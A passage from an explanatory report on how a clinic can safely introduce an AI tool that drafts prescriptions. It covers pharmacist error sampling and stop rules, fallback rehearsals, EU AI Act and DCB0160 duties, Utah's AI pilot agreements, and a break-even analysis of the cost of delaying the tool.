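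In the clinic, the pharmacist answers every report within a working day, and only the person who filed a report can close it. She needs the same version of the tool as the doctors, which Cerner's help desk lacked. She also needs a saved copy of the notes, the draft and the version number, because an AI tool may produce a different draft from the same notes each time. Once a week she posts a list of open reports and how long each has been open, so that doctors can see whether reporting does any good.

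#### Stop rules and a rehearsed fallback

While only three doctors use the tool, the pharmacist checks all of their roughly 250 prescriptions a week. Once more doctors use it, she checks a sample of 500 of the 1,000 prescriptions the clinic writes each week. At the old error rate, she would expect 10 errors in each sample. The clinic pauses the tool if she finds 20 or more, which would happen in about 1 week in 300 if the error rate had not changed.

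That limit would catch a disaster but is slow to detect a moderate rise in errors. If errors rise by 62%, as in the Australian trial, she would expect 16 a week and would reach 20 in only about one week in five. The clinic therefore adds a limit of 55 errors over any four weeks, compared with the 40 expected without a rise. This limit would catch a 62% rise about nine times in ten, with about a 1 in 70 chance of a false alarm in any four weeks. The clinic also stops the tool at once if a drafted prescription causes a serious injury, whatever the error count.

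Stop rules guard against managers who come to see early trouble as normal, as TSB's did with its outages in 2017. The evidence that managers do this is good, but it comes from case histories, not from comparisons of organizations with and without such rules. Utah's regulators can similarly change or cancel Doctronic's pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. In April 2026 the medical board asked them to suspend it, but they declined because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

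If the clinic stops using the tool, doctors go back to typing, but by then the appointment schedule may be based on the faster way of working. The clinic rehearses this in the first month by switching the tool off for one ordinary afternoon, without changing the schedule, to see how far behind the doctors fall. The gaps that HSSIB found in training for system failures support this rehearsal, as does TSB's 48-hour plan.

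### Closing the transition window

To end the changeover period, the clinic deletes obsolete shortcuts and dosing guides and withdraws the project team's temporary access to patient records. The best evidence for this step is the Knight Capital incident, which involved abandoned code.

The pharmacist then reconciles the records of 300 patients picked at random. For each patient, she compares the medicine list the tool reads with the pharmacy's dispensing records, and phones the patient to check what they are taking. If all 300 match, the rule of three puts the true share of wrong lists below 1%. The VA's faulty drug codes are strong evidence for doing this, because a check of this kind could have exposed them much sooner.

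Deciding who keeps the old skill is harder, because the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies suggest different answers. As a compromise, every doctor at the clinic writes prescriptions without the tool one day a month, with the days staggered. This is a small burden and regularly gives the pharmacist a few unaided prescriptions for comparison. New doctors spend their first month without the tool, since they have no earlier habit to fall back on.

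Error rates must also have settled. The pharmacist repeats her sample at three, six and twelve months, including some weeks after the extra staff time has ended. When the supplier releases its next model, the changeover period starts again. By then the clinic has 1,500 old cases with known answers and can run the new version on them in an afternoon, though it needs to add fresh cases from time to time to match its current patients.

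### Duties and official guidance

The EU AI Act will require a clinic in the European Union to do some of this. It puts duties on *deployers*, the organizations that use an AI system in their work, as well as on the companies that make it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A tool that drafts prescriptions would probably count as one, because it would probably be a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment.

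Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the maker's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the maker and the authorities. They must also tell employees before introducing such a system at work.

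These duties were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, and Parliament and the member states' governments backed the later dates in spring 2026. A duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they use took effect in February 2025, though the Commission's proposal would soften it.

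The English health service already has a binding standard, DCB0160, for organizations that deploy health software. Each organization must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and what it has done about each one, and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough to use. The standard also covers later changes to the system and its eventual removal, so it fits the whole transition better than a one-time approval.

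In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, issued voluntary guidance on responsible use of AI. It recommends a governance structure, local checks for risk and bias, continuing monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of AI-related incidents to bodies that can share the lessons.

None of the three sets a number of clean cases or a limit at which to stop, so a clinic could comply with all of them and still rely on a trial of 50 patients. The value of the hazard log or monitoring plan depends on the numbers the clinic puts in it.

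Whoever permits the use of a tool does not become responsible for it by doing so. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for Nolla for twelve months but does not endorse the product, and it bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal law, which leaves open whether Nolla's app needs approval as a medical device.

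### The cost of waiting

The strongest objection to preparation is that it delays a tool that may prevent errors. The break-even calculation can test this objection. The clinic now makes 80 errors a month. If it launched the tool without preparation and errors rose by 62% for 70 days, as in Australia, it would make about 114 extra errors. If preparation halved that increase, it would prevent 57 of them. Half is a guess, since nobody has measured how much preparation helps, though Seattle's experience after Pittsburgh's suggests that it can.

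Against this, the clinic loses the errors that the settled tool would have prevented during the delay.

| Errors prevented per month once settled | Delay | Errors the delay costs | Errors saved by a smaller spike | Net effect of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Two months | 48 | 57 | 9 fewer errors |
| 48 | Two months | 96 | 57 | 39 more errors |
| 24 | Two weeks | 12 | 57 | 45 fewer errors |
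| 48 | Two weeks | 24 | 57 | 33 fewer errors |

The objection therefore holds when preparation is slow and the tool is very good. It is much weaker against a two-week plan, which is feasible for this clinic because the baseline comes from existing records and 1,500 shadow cases take eight working days. A clinic that writes 20 prescriptions a day would need 15 weeks for the same test, so it would do better to pool its cases with other clinics, or to accept a weaker bound and check every draft for longer.

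For patients who would otherwise get no prescription, delaying an AI tool may do more harm than the errors the delay prevents. The Utah Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and Nolla makes a similar argument about access to dermatologists. Utah's staged reviews let such patients get treatment while the state gathers evidence. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 acne patients, so the caution mostly takes up the doctor's time. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. It also recorded no robust evidence of benefit yet, because the state had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.
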